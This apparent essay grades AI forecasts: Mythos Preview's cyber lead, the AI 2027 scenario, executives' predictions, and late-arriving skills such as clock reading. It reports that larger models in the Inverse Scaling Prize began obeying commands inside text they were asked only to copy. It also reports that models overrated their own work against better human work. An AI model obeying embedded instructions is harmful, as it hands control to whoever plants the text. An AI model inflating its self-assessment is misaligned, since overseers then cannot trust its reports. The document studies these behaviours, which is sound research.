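Planning for a possibility is sensible, but no one can grade it as a forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* did later treat GPT-5.6 Sol and the related model Luna as high in both cybersecurity and biology. For a later model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking ability. Under the framework's guideline for that level, OpenAI should halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, so outsiders had good reason to want a forecast of when a model would reach it.

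*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot reliably predict the specific capabilities of future models. Evaluators can instead watch for precursors, which are easier skills that they expect to appear before a dangerous one. This works only if the gap between the two is long enough for evaluators to run a test in between, and a better training method could produce both skills at once.

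In biology, the precursor appeared before the high rating. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it reported that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and called this a possible leading indicator. Three months later, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a high rating. Three months would have been very little time to build safeguards from nothing, but OpenAI had already introduced early versions with o3.

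### Claude Mythos Preview against the trend

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and described a leap in its ability both to find software flaws and to exploit them. The company gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing, a program for securing important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence for each claim.

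For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks using a modified version of the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability. It then compared Mythos Preview with the straight-line trend in scores since early 2025.

The gap in months is the time between a model's release and the date when the line reaches its score. If the line rose by two points a month and a model scored 14 points above it, the model would be seven months ahead. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. The extended line reaches Mythos Preview's score around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

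Epoch AI made this comparison after the release, so it measures how unusual the model was, not how far a registered forecast missed. The choice of benchmarks could affect the result. Mythos Preview had nearly reached the maximum score on older ones such as Cybench, so much of its lead came from a few difficult ones, including one that Anthropic had created. Epoch AI also had to correct for impossible tasks. ExploitGym is a set of 898 real flaws, and its creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of them allowed the required attack, so Epoch AI treated 65%, or about 584 successes, as a perfect score. A model with 292 successes would get 50% instead of 33%. Any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results.

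Some published tests used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, so critics had reason to see little difference between the two models. The version Anthropic gave to its partners was much stronger. In one simulated network attack, it succeeded in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Epoch AI could not include that result in its index because the testers hadn't published the model's average progress, so the index may slightly understate Mythos Preview's lead.

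The British government's AI Security Institute also found a clear improvement, but its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* stresses that hacking performance was already rising rapidly. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. At that pace, the tasks would become about 1.8 times as long in seven months.

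Whether Mythos Preview broke the trend also depends on whether the trend is plotted against model size or date. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that it did not, after accounting for its larger size and the time since earlier models. If so, it might sit close to the line on a chart of ability against model size. A forecaster working from dates would still have been surprised, because the return to larger models was a change from the earlier pattern.

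### Finding flaws

Epoch AI could not build a similar trend for finding flaws, because no public benchmark of that skill still had room for improvement. Instead, it counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organizations recorded. The total was 2.42 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.62 times the baseline in May.

Higher spending could explain much of that increase. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for the model, and companies that search far more code will find more flaws even with an older model. The security startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because recognizing a flaw in selected code is easier than finding it in a large program.

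Curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, is a better test because its maintainers had already used other AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Mozilla, however, rated it as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw.

Epoch AI concluded that the size of the practical gain was unclear. It thought the main improvements were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws were serious. People still have to check each report, so these improvements could save security teams a lot of work even if the model found few flaws that earlier models would have missed. A model that can write a working attack can show that the flaw is real.

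## AI 2027 and company leaders: forecasts that ran ahead of events

Most outside forecasters expected too little from AI, but a few people published dates that turned out to be too early. The easiest to check are in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own programming early in 2027 and has a superintelligent AI by the end of that year. The scenario gives figures for benchmark scores, revenue, company valuations and computing capacity along the way. Its dates follow the course of events the group thought most likely, and most of the group's median estimates were later.

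In February 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027's predictions using data up to the end of 2025. They reported that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The project raised the figure to about 75% in July, and to between 70% and 90% later that summer.

### The pace multiplier

A multiplier of 1 means events kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out and $500 billion six months later, in October 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June, after two to three months. Dividing the scenario's time by the actual time gives a multiplier between 0.33 and 0.5. Lifland gave the group's own figure, 0.44, in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts.

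Forecasters can also use the multiplier to adjust the scenario's later dates. In the scenario, the step from automated programming to superintelligence begins 21 months after publication, in January 2027, and ends 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or December 2027 and mid-2029. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the same range, then move it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expect computing capacity and research staff to grow more slowly.

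The 65% figure depends on how they averaged the predictions. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing capacity, which was mostly on pace. Weighting all 15 equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging first within each category and then across categories gave between 58% and 66%.

Suppose, for example, that the seven computing predictions all score 1.0 and the other eight, split evenly among four categories, all score 0.5. The average over predictions is 11/15, or 0.73. The average over the five categories is 3/5, or 0.60, because computing counts for a fifth of the total instead of almost half.

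AI Futures Project prefers the category average because it is mainly uncertain about how capable a given amount of computing makes a model, not about how much computing companies will buy. The reason is sensible, but the choice of average changes the result by at least as much as the July revision did.

### Which parts were behind

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Well behind |
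| 80% time horizon | Curve published in April 2025 | Slower growth | 0.66 |
| 80% time horizon | Typical path from the forecasting model | About the same growth | 1.04 |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
| Speed-up of AI research | Estimate for early 2025 was too high | Far below the scenario | 0.17 |

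The SWE-bench Verified prediction was for a 13-point rise from 72%, but models gained only 2.5 points. The AI Digest survey's prediction was also too high.

The time horizon forecast has two grades because Kokotajlo and Lifland published the wrong curve. Their forecasting model produced many possible paths, and they meant to show a typical one among those that led to a superhuman AI programmer in March 2027. They drew a simplified curve as a placeholder, in which each doubling of the horizon took 15% less time than the one before, but ran out of time to replace it.

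If the first doubling on such a curve takes four months and each later one takes 15% less time than the one before, the second takes 3.4 months and the tenth takes less than one. All the doublings, however many there are, fit within about 27 months (4/0.15).

Readers could hold the group only to the curve it published, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the forecast. The 1.04 is better evidence about the model behind the forecast, but it covers only 2025. A typical path from that model reaches an 80% horizon of about 120 hours (three working weeks) at the end of 2026. The record METR published in May 2026 was just over three hours. Reaching 120 hours by December would have taken more than five further doublings, one every six or seven weeks.

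Revenue has moved further ahead of the scenario since the first grading. Todd compares AI 2027's forecast of $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026 with the roughly $65 billion that Anthropic was earning by then. Valuations caught up with the scenario. In the Second Thoughts discussion, Lifland judged them about on trend in the spring, with private-market prices near the scenario's $1 trillion for April 2026. A reader who preferred official figures put OpenAI at $852 billion.

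### The speed-up of AI research

The rest of the scenario depends on how much AI speeds up its own development. AI 2027 has AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and the faster research then produces AI that speeds it up further. Second Thoughts therefore argued that this speedup was the most important part of the forecast, and that its score of 0.17 mattered more than the overall 65%.

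Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that they set the starting point too high. After they published the scenario, METR ran a randomized trial in which experienced open-source programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The group lowered its estimate for early 2025, and its estimate for the end of the year was close to what it had originally assumed for the beginning.

That kind of error lowers the multiplier sharply. Suppose a scenario has the speed-up rising from 1.2 to 1.4 over a year, while it actually rises from 1.0 to 1.2. The speed-up increases at the predicted rate but only reaches the scenario's starting level, so the multiplier is zero. A multiplier of 0.17 is therefore compatible with an accurate forecast of the rate, as Kokotajlo argues. The lower level still matters, because a smaller speed-up produces less extra research.

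AI Futures Project now relies heavily on this measure to forecast when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) assumes that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo puts the current speed-up for coding at 2, the doubling time at five months and the speed-up needed at 20. The speed-up minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

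The current speed-up is hard to measure. A later METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 gave an average estimate of 4, which may be too high. With the other assumptions unchanged, starting from 1.2 gives a forecast of 33 months, and starting from 4 gives 13 months.

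More recent evidence suggests that the scenario may not be far off on this measure. According to Globaia, METR examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI. METR would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The estimate is close to AI 2027's figure of 1.9, but it covers one company and compares rates of progress, which is not quite what the scenario predicted.

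### What changed between the grades

The rise from 65% to between 70% and 90% is partly real, since revenue and valuations grew quickly in 2026, and partly the result of a change in what the group counted. In the later grading, the group dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor one on SWE-bench Verified, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It also graded the research speed-up separately for public and internal models.

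The group considers most of its descriptions of 2025 accurate, though some were easy to get right. For example, AI 2027 predicted that companies would train models to follow a written specification, which they were already doing. It also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the group estimated the actual lead at zero to two months. AI 2027 predicted that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but this had not happened by the summer. Its largest quantitative error was overestimating public attention to AI, which hardly rose in the survey the group had chosen.

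These errors are smaller than those of most forecasts from the same period. Models came close to Todd's FrontierMath forecast for 2030 about 13 months after he made it, instead of about 64. His forecast was therefore too slow by a factor of nearly 5, partly because the benchmark was revised in June 2026. AI 2027 was too fast by a factor of perhaps 1.1 to 1.4.

A reader of Second Thoughts objected that AI 2027 is two stories, one of ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap afterwards, and that success in predicting the first does not support the second. The objection is right about the evidence so far, because most of the predictions whose dates have passed required only extending trends in revenue and computing, while the leap depends on how automation affects AI research.

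### Amodei on 90% of the code

Company leaders rarely publish anything as detailed as AI 2027, but some have given dates. On 10 March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, which published the transcript as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He described a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said he thought "we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it, but that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the design decisions.

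He did not say whose code he meant. The most generous reading is that he meant Anthropic's own, and a reasonable criterion is the share of AI-written lines among those merged into the company's shared code by 10 September 2025.

By that criterion the prediction was wrong. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated in October 2025 that the company-wide average was about 50%, although a minority of teams had reached 90%. The estimate relies partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. Counting every single-use script would bring the share closer to 90%.

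For the industry as a whole, the prediction was much further off. When The Information asked Claude to grade it after six months, Claude gave it an F and estimated from surveys that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence for the exact figure, but even a large error would leave the share far below 90%.

Amodei has defended the prediction several times. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but narrowed this to "many teams" when Benioff asked. In early 2026, in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said it had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic. He also called 90% of lines "a very weak criterion" and complained that people thought he had predicted companies would need 90% fewer engineers.

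He is right about that last point, since he said in the original remarks that programmers would still have work to do. Redwood Research also notes that people often misquote his twelve-month remark as a firm prediction. But a few teams reaching 90% does not make the statement true of Anthropic as a whole.

The share of code written by AI kept rising. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said AI wrote all of his code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase, up from low single digits in February 2025. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, gives a higher figure, but the article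 also puts the share of production code at more than 80%.

Even a correct prediction would have revealed little about productivity. Suppose engineers spend 40% of their time writing code and AI takes over 90% of that work. They save 36% of their time, so they work about 1.6 times as fast. They may also have AI write code that nobody would otherwise have written, which raises AI's share of the lines without speeding up the original work. Redwood Research guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive.

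### Agents and research interns

In January 2025 Sam Altman suggested that AI agents might join the workforce that year. A fair test is whether businesses were paying for agents to do substantial work by December, and in programming they were. Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months.

General-purpose agents were much less successful. AI Futures Project notes that products such as ChatGPT agent struggled to attract users. Todd puts the share of work tasks done with AI assistance at 5.7% at the end of 2025, above the 4% that most forecasters expected, but his figure also includes tasks where people only asked a chatbot for help. Altman had said only that his suggestion might come true, and it did for one occupation.

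OpenAI also aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026, and announced that month that it had succeeded. Whether it did depends on what one expects of an intern, because the job title doesn't set a specific test. If the criterion is completing most half-day research tasks without help, OpenAI narrowly missed it. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

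OpenAI's claim is defensible, because human interns also need help and the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs. But OpenAI set the goal, collected the data and decided whether it had succeeded, much as it had decided when ChatGPT agent deserved a high rating for biological risk.

### Do six months mean six to 18?

Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, readers should expect it in six to 18 months. The table applies this rule to claims that included a date or year.

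| Claim | Due | Outcome | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | About 50% at Anthropic after 7 months, over 80% after 14 | More than twice as long as the later deadline |
| Amodei, March 2025: models may reach Anthropic's third safety level | End of 2025 | Anthropic applied the level in 2025 | On time |
| Altman, January 2025: agents may join the workforce | End of 2025 | Mostly in programming | Partly on time |
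| Elon Musk, 2024: AI probably smarter than any single human | 2025 | Mostly false | Late |
| OpenAI: an automated research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI announced success | On time by its own judgement |
| OpenAI, 2025: "very small discoveries" in 2026, more significant ones from 2028 | 2026 and 2028 | Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026 | Early |

Amodei's claim about code is the best test, because it has a number and a short deadline. The share of Anthropic's code written by AI rose from about 50% to over 80% in the seven months to May 2026. At that rate it would have reached 90% in the summer, within the 18 months that Todd allows. The forecast about the safety level is a weaker success, because Anthropic applied that level when it could not rule out that the stricter safeguards were necessary.

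OpenAI's statement about discoveries is an exception to the rule. The company expected only very small ones in 2026, but its model then solved a Millennium problem.

That statement and the verdict on Musk come from *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public predictions. Most of the predictions whose dates had passed overestimated AI. But according to the collection, people who expect dramatic progress are the most likely to make memorable predictions, which could skew the sample toward overestimates. Todd's rule has the same weakness, since nobody has a full list of what company leaders promised.

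The rule is also too loose to be useful over longer periods. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it expected powerful AI, with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Tripling that wait of about two years would put the latest date around 2031. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes a much stricter test, which would count the forecast as clearly wrong if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously could not do any of several things, such as automating AI research almost completely.

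### Benchmark scores and useful work

AI 2027 predicted higher scores on SWE-bench Verified and lower revenue than actually occurred. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $60 billion in annualized revenue. The blog Second Thoughts considers that enormous for such a young technology but small for models as capable as the benchmarks implied.

Part of the explanation is that models can do much longer tasks when the work is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon on easily checked software tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected it to be four times as long. On random tasks from AI companies' work, the horizon is shorter than on METR's. A model with a five-hour horizon on METR's tasks could therefore have a horizon of 100 hours, or two and a half working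 weeks, on tasks with good automatic tests, but less than five hours on ordinary ones.

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two have almost the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on benchmarks.

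The test covers one small research organization, whose staff judged the kind of work they do themselves. The test also doesn't show that the models were useless, because two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. Work that falls short of an employee's can still be worth buying if it is cheap and quick, which may be why revenue has grown so fast.

On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. A company that relied on its models to judge themselves would probably conclude too early that they had reached an employee's standard.

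## Simple skills that arrived late

Language models could write essays before they could reliably count the letters in a word, and they won olympiad gold before they could read a clock. On some simple tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones. People who expected every skill to improve with size were wrong about these tasks, as were people who expected the failures to last.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

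In 2022 researchers offered $250,000 in prizes for tasks on which language models got worse as they grew. They suspected that a model trained to predict human text would also learn some of the bad habits in it. The contest drew 99 submissions, of which 11 won $5,000 each (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, *Inverse Scaling*, 2023). The organizers ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to check that the trends also appeared in models the entrants could not have tested.

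One winner was Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether somebody was right to take a bet. The prompt begins with ten worked examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. In one, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of earning $5. He plays and loses $900, and the correct answer is that he was wrong to play.

The last question breaks that pattern. David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5. He plays and earns $5. The bet loses $46.70 on average, so playing was a bad decision, but a model that has learned the rule "whoever won money was right" will answer that it was a good one.

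The smallest models scored about 50%, which is chance. Accuracy fell below chance at around 10²² FLOP of training compute. Among OpenAI's models, accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation they call speculative: each task contains an easier "distractor" task. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models ignore it and do the real task.

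Suppose a model applies the correct rule to some of the questions and, on the rest, either guesses or follows the misleading pattern, which always gives the wrong answer. A small model guesses every time and scores 50%. A medium-sized model applies the correct rule to 5% of the questions and follows the pattern on 90% of the others, so it scores about 10%. A large model applies the correct rule to 95% of the questions and scores at least 95%. The score drops by 40 points between the small and medium-sized models, even though the useful skill has improved slightly.

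Wei and colleagues retested all 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which used about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. The table combines their results with those for GPT-4.

| Task | What the model must do | PaLM, as size increased | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds | Fell, then rose | 100% |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures | Fell, then rose | No result |
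| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid logical argument | Fell, then rose | Nearly perfect |
| NeQA | Notice the word "not" in a question | Fell, then rose | No result |
| Resisting Correction | Copy a sentence without fixing its typo | Fell, then rose | No result |
| Memo Trap | End a famous saying with a different word | Fell, then rose | Below chance |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after misleading examples | Rose | Nearly perfect |
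| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that adds information | Fell | Good |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Fell | Mixed |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | Fell | No result |
| Prompt Injection | Copy a command without obeying it | Fell | No result |

PaLM's scores turned upward on six tasks and improved throughout on a seventh. But on four of the six (Modus Tollens, NeQA, Resisting Correction and Memo Trap), the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest. Memo Trap hardly counts as a reversal, because PaLM's improvement was slight and GPT-4 scored below every GPT-3 model.

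A forecaster who extended the Hindsight Neglect trend from the contest's models would have mistakenly expected GPT-4 to get almost every question wrong. The same method would have been too optimistic on Prompt Injection, where models improved until about 10²¹ FLOP as they learned to copy the text, then got worse as they began following the commands inside it. In both cases a second ability reversed the trend. Hu and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for tasks that departed from a power law.

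Better prompts gave some warning of the reversals. When Wei and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt, the four trends that were still falling on PaLM flattened or turned upward. When the example also showed its reasoning, PaLM models of every size scored almost 100% on Modus Tollens, so even the smallest could evidently do the task, and the original prompt had hidden that ability. A forecaster who sees a declining score can easily check whether the prompt is hiding an ability before concluding that scale is harmful.

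Reasoning models have since done well on most of the prize tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested o3, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on nine of them. Longer reasoning mostly helped or made no difference, and most models were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect. But the paper introduced new tasks on which longer reasoning made answers worse.

### Counting letters

For about two years, chatbots that could explain quantum mechanics often miscounted the r's in "strawberry". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, attributes the mistake to how text is split into tokens. Most developers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair, so common chunks of words become single tokens.

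A tokenizer might split "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives a number for each token, and the number for "berry" doesn't show that the token contains two r's. The model has that information only if it has learned how the token is spelled. A larger model receives the same input, although it may have learned more spellings.

Reasoning helps because a model can write a word out one letter at a time, which turns each letter into a separate token that it can count. A model that can run code can instead count the letters with a one-line program.

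Training on the famous example may also have helped, but in a less useful way. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), the leading models answered the strawberry question correctly in November 2025 but still failed on slight variations. Gemini miscounted when the word had an extra r and the question included a distracting parenthesis. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the question itself. If so, the correct answer showed little about whether the models could count letters in other words. The variations were a better test, though the paper shows only a few, and they were designed to trip the models up.

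A year later, models still had trouble with letters in pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper from late November, includes an example question about the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Models from several companies got it wrong.

### Multiplying long numbers

Language models could not multiply exactly, which seemed absurd because pocket calculators have done so for half a century. A model that answers immediately predicts the digits of the answer from left to right instead of running a multiplication procedure, but the first digits depend on carries from the digits to their right.

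The number of steps also grows quickly with the length of the numbers. Multiplying two three-digit numbers by hand takes nine single-digit products, and multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes 100. If a model gets each product right 99% of the time and makes no other mistakes, it will get all of them right 91% of the time for the three-digit numbers and 37% for the ten-digit ones. With 99.9% accuracy on each product, the ten-digit figure rises to 90%, but the figure for 30-digit numbers, which need 900 products, is only 41%. Better models can therefore multiply longer numbers without becoming reliable at every length.

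Writing out the steps lets a model work from right to left and check its work, so reasoning models can multiply much longer numbers. Running code solves the problem completely, and frontier models now do this routinely. Epoch AI allows it even on FrontierMath. A forecast that a model "will not be able to multiply 20-digit numbers" could therefore be right or wrong depending on whether the tester allows tools.

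### Reading clocks

In September 2025 Alek Safar launched ClockBench, a test of reading 180 analogue clock faces. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that in the first results, five people read the clocks correctly 89.1% of the time, while the best of 11 models did so 13.3% of the time. The median human error was three minutes, and the best model's was an hour.

Nobody appears to have registered a forecast for this benchmark. When it launched, The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reported that it was unclear whether larger versions of existing methods would be enough. The best score then rose fivefold in a year.

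| Source of the score | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, September 2025 | 13.3% | 89.1% |
| Undated leaderboard that includes Gemini 3 Pro | 39.4% | 90.7% |
| AI Index, 2026 | 50.1% | Not given |
| Leaderboard, September 2026 | 66.7% | 90.7% |

The 50.1% comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which contrasts it with the olympiad gold. GPT-5.6 Sol Max holds the September 2026 record. Safar's benchmark has grown since its launch, so the scores may not be strictly comparable, but a rise this large is hard to attribute to changes in the test.

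The early gains did not come from reasoning. In the undated leaderboard on ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page, the ordinary version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4% and the version that reasons first scored 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 High and GPT-5 Pro, which reason at length, each scored 11.1%. The page suggests that reading clocks requires reasoning about the image itself, but that models reason in text. If a model misjudges where a hand points, further reasoning about the wrong angle will not correct the error.

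Models' trouble reading clocks probably starts with their training data. Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, think models had seen too few clocks showing different times. Advertisers often set clocks to 10:10, and *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that many models tended to answer "10:10" whatever the clock showed.

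Results from a much smaller program support that explanation. ItsAboutTime, an image-recognition network from 2022, was trained to read clocks using synthetic images and real photographs. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) used it alongside GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 to check a system that draws clocks at a requested time. The table shows how often each of the three judged both hands to be within six degrees of the correct position, which is equivalent to one minute for the minute hand.

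| Reader | Quarter-hour times | Other times |
|---|---|---|
| ItsAboutTime | 77.7% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.8% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1% | 46.7% |

According to ItsAboutTime, the drawings were equally accurate in both columns, so the two large models were probably misreading many clocks that showed times such as 3:37. There is some doubt about this because people checked only the quarter-hour clocks. Still, the pattern suggests that by late 2026 the best general models could usually read common hand positions but were much less precise between them.

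The form of the input mattered for drawing clocks, as it did for letters. Four existing image generators put both hands in the right place less than 1% of the time, often drawing 10:10 instead. When Güzelant and colleagues trained one of them on their clock pictures using ordinary text prompts, it still scored below 1%. It reached 63% to 78% when they supplied the angles of the hands as numbers in a form that the model could use directly.

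### Confident false statements

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the start-up Inflection AI, predicted that language models would largely stop making false statements by 2025. Progress at the time was encouraging. OpenAI had just reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on internal tests of factual accuracy designed to provoke errors.

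The prediction included no threshold, but it failed under any ordinary interpretation. In October 2025, *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* reported that GPT-5 had concluded a meter showing 20 amperes read 26. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reported five security flaws in the curl library, but the lead maintainer confirmed only one.

Kelly and colleagues come closest to giving a current rate of invented facts, although they measured wrong answers to simple questions instead. They gave 18 models 544 such questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

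The prompts come in groups of four variations. On average, the top five models answered all four correctly in only 85.8% of the groups, but they answered at least one correctly in every group. Their failures are occasional lapses in skills they have. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, would answer all four correctly in 89% of the groups, which is close to the measured figure.

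Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols, which is consistent with the early clock scores.

Small error rates also add up over a long answer, as they do over a long multiplication, so readers may still need to check answers even after the rate of false statements has fallen a long way. Suleyman may have been right that false statements would become less common, but "largely eliminated" requires a far lower rate than models have reached even on elementary questions.

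### Late milestones from the 2016 survey

In the 2016 round of the AI Impacts survey, Katja Grace asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the answers in 2023. Six milestones had arrived earlier than the median forecast, and six were overdue. The table lists the overdue ones, followed by two in mathematics for comparison.

| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016 | Median forecast in 2022 |
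|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 |
| Beat the best people at StarCraft | 2020 | 2025 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' training | 2021 | 2027 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | Mid-2021 | 2027 |
| Provide telephone banking as well as a person | 2022 | 2027 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | 2027 |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 |
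| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 |

Angry Birds was the researchers' worst miss. They were 90% sure that AI would beat the best players by 2023. The game requires a player to predict how a pile of blocks will collapse, which people do by eye. Another possible reason is that few researchers have tried hard to win it, since nobody would pay much for the result. Cotra suspects the same of the child's birthday party.

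Folding laundry is hard for robots because cloth takes a different shape every time and there is no equivalent of the internet's text to learn from. Lack of interest doesn't explain the delay, since the task is worth a great deal of money. Companies have since demonstrated robots that fold clothes, but the demonstrations don't establish that the robots fold as well as the best people do, which the milestone requires.

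The researchers had expected AI to master Angry Birds 46 years before it could prove publishable theorems. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. How easy a task is for people was evidently a poor guide to when AI would be able to do it. In the 2022 survey, Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which researchers expected AI to reach milestones and the order in which it did.

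The new dates for the overdue milestones also suggest that respondents were not tracking progress closely. In the second survey, six years after the first, the forecast date for Angry Birds was four years later than before, and the date for laundry was five and a half years later. In both surveys, researchers expected AI to reach the Angry Birds milestone within a few years.

### Were the failures chosen afterwards?

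Much of the evidence above comes from searches for tasks that AI cannot do. Such searches will always find some, so a list of failures does not show that progress is slow. The Inverse Scaling Prize paid people to find failures, and nobody knows how many tasks entrants tried and discarded because larger models did better. Kelly and colleagues chose their starting prompts partly because a failure on them would be surprising. Their results can show which models are more reliable, but not how often models fail at simple questions in general.

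It applies much less to the 2016 milestones, because Grace fixed the list before anyone knew the outcomes. Half of the 12 clear misses in Alexander's grading were late. The 2021 Hypermind contest also set its questions in advance, and progress was slower than forecast on one of its four benchmarks, adversarial CIFAR-10. Some skills therefore did arrive late, but not in every set of forecasts. When Alexander graded the 2022 answers to Grace's 32 questions, nine milestones had arrived earlier than forecast and none had arrived late.

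Choosing tasks because models fail at them also makes later progress look faster. A score of 13% has much more room to rise than to fall, and publishing it gives developers a reason to work on the skill. The clock scores after September 2025 are still a fair test of how quickly models can learn a skill once people notice it is missing, but they are weak evidence about skills nobody has thought to test.

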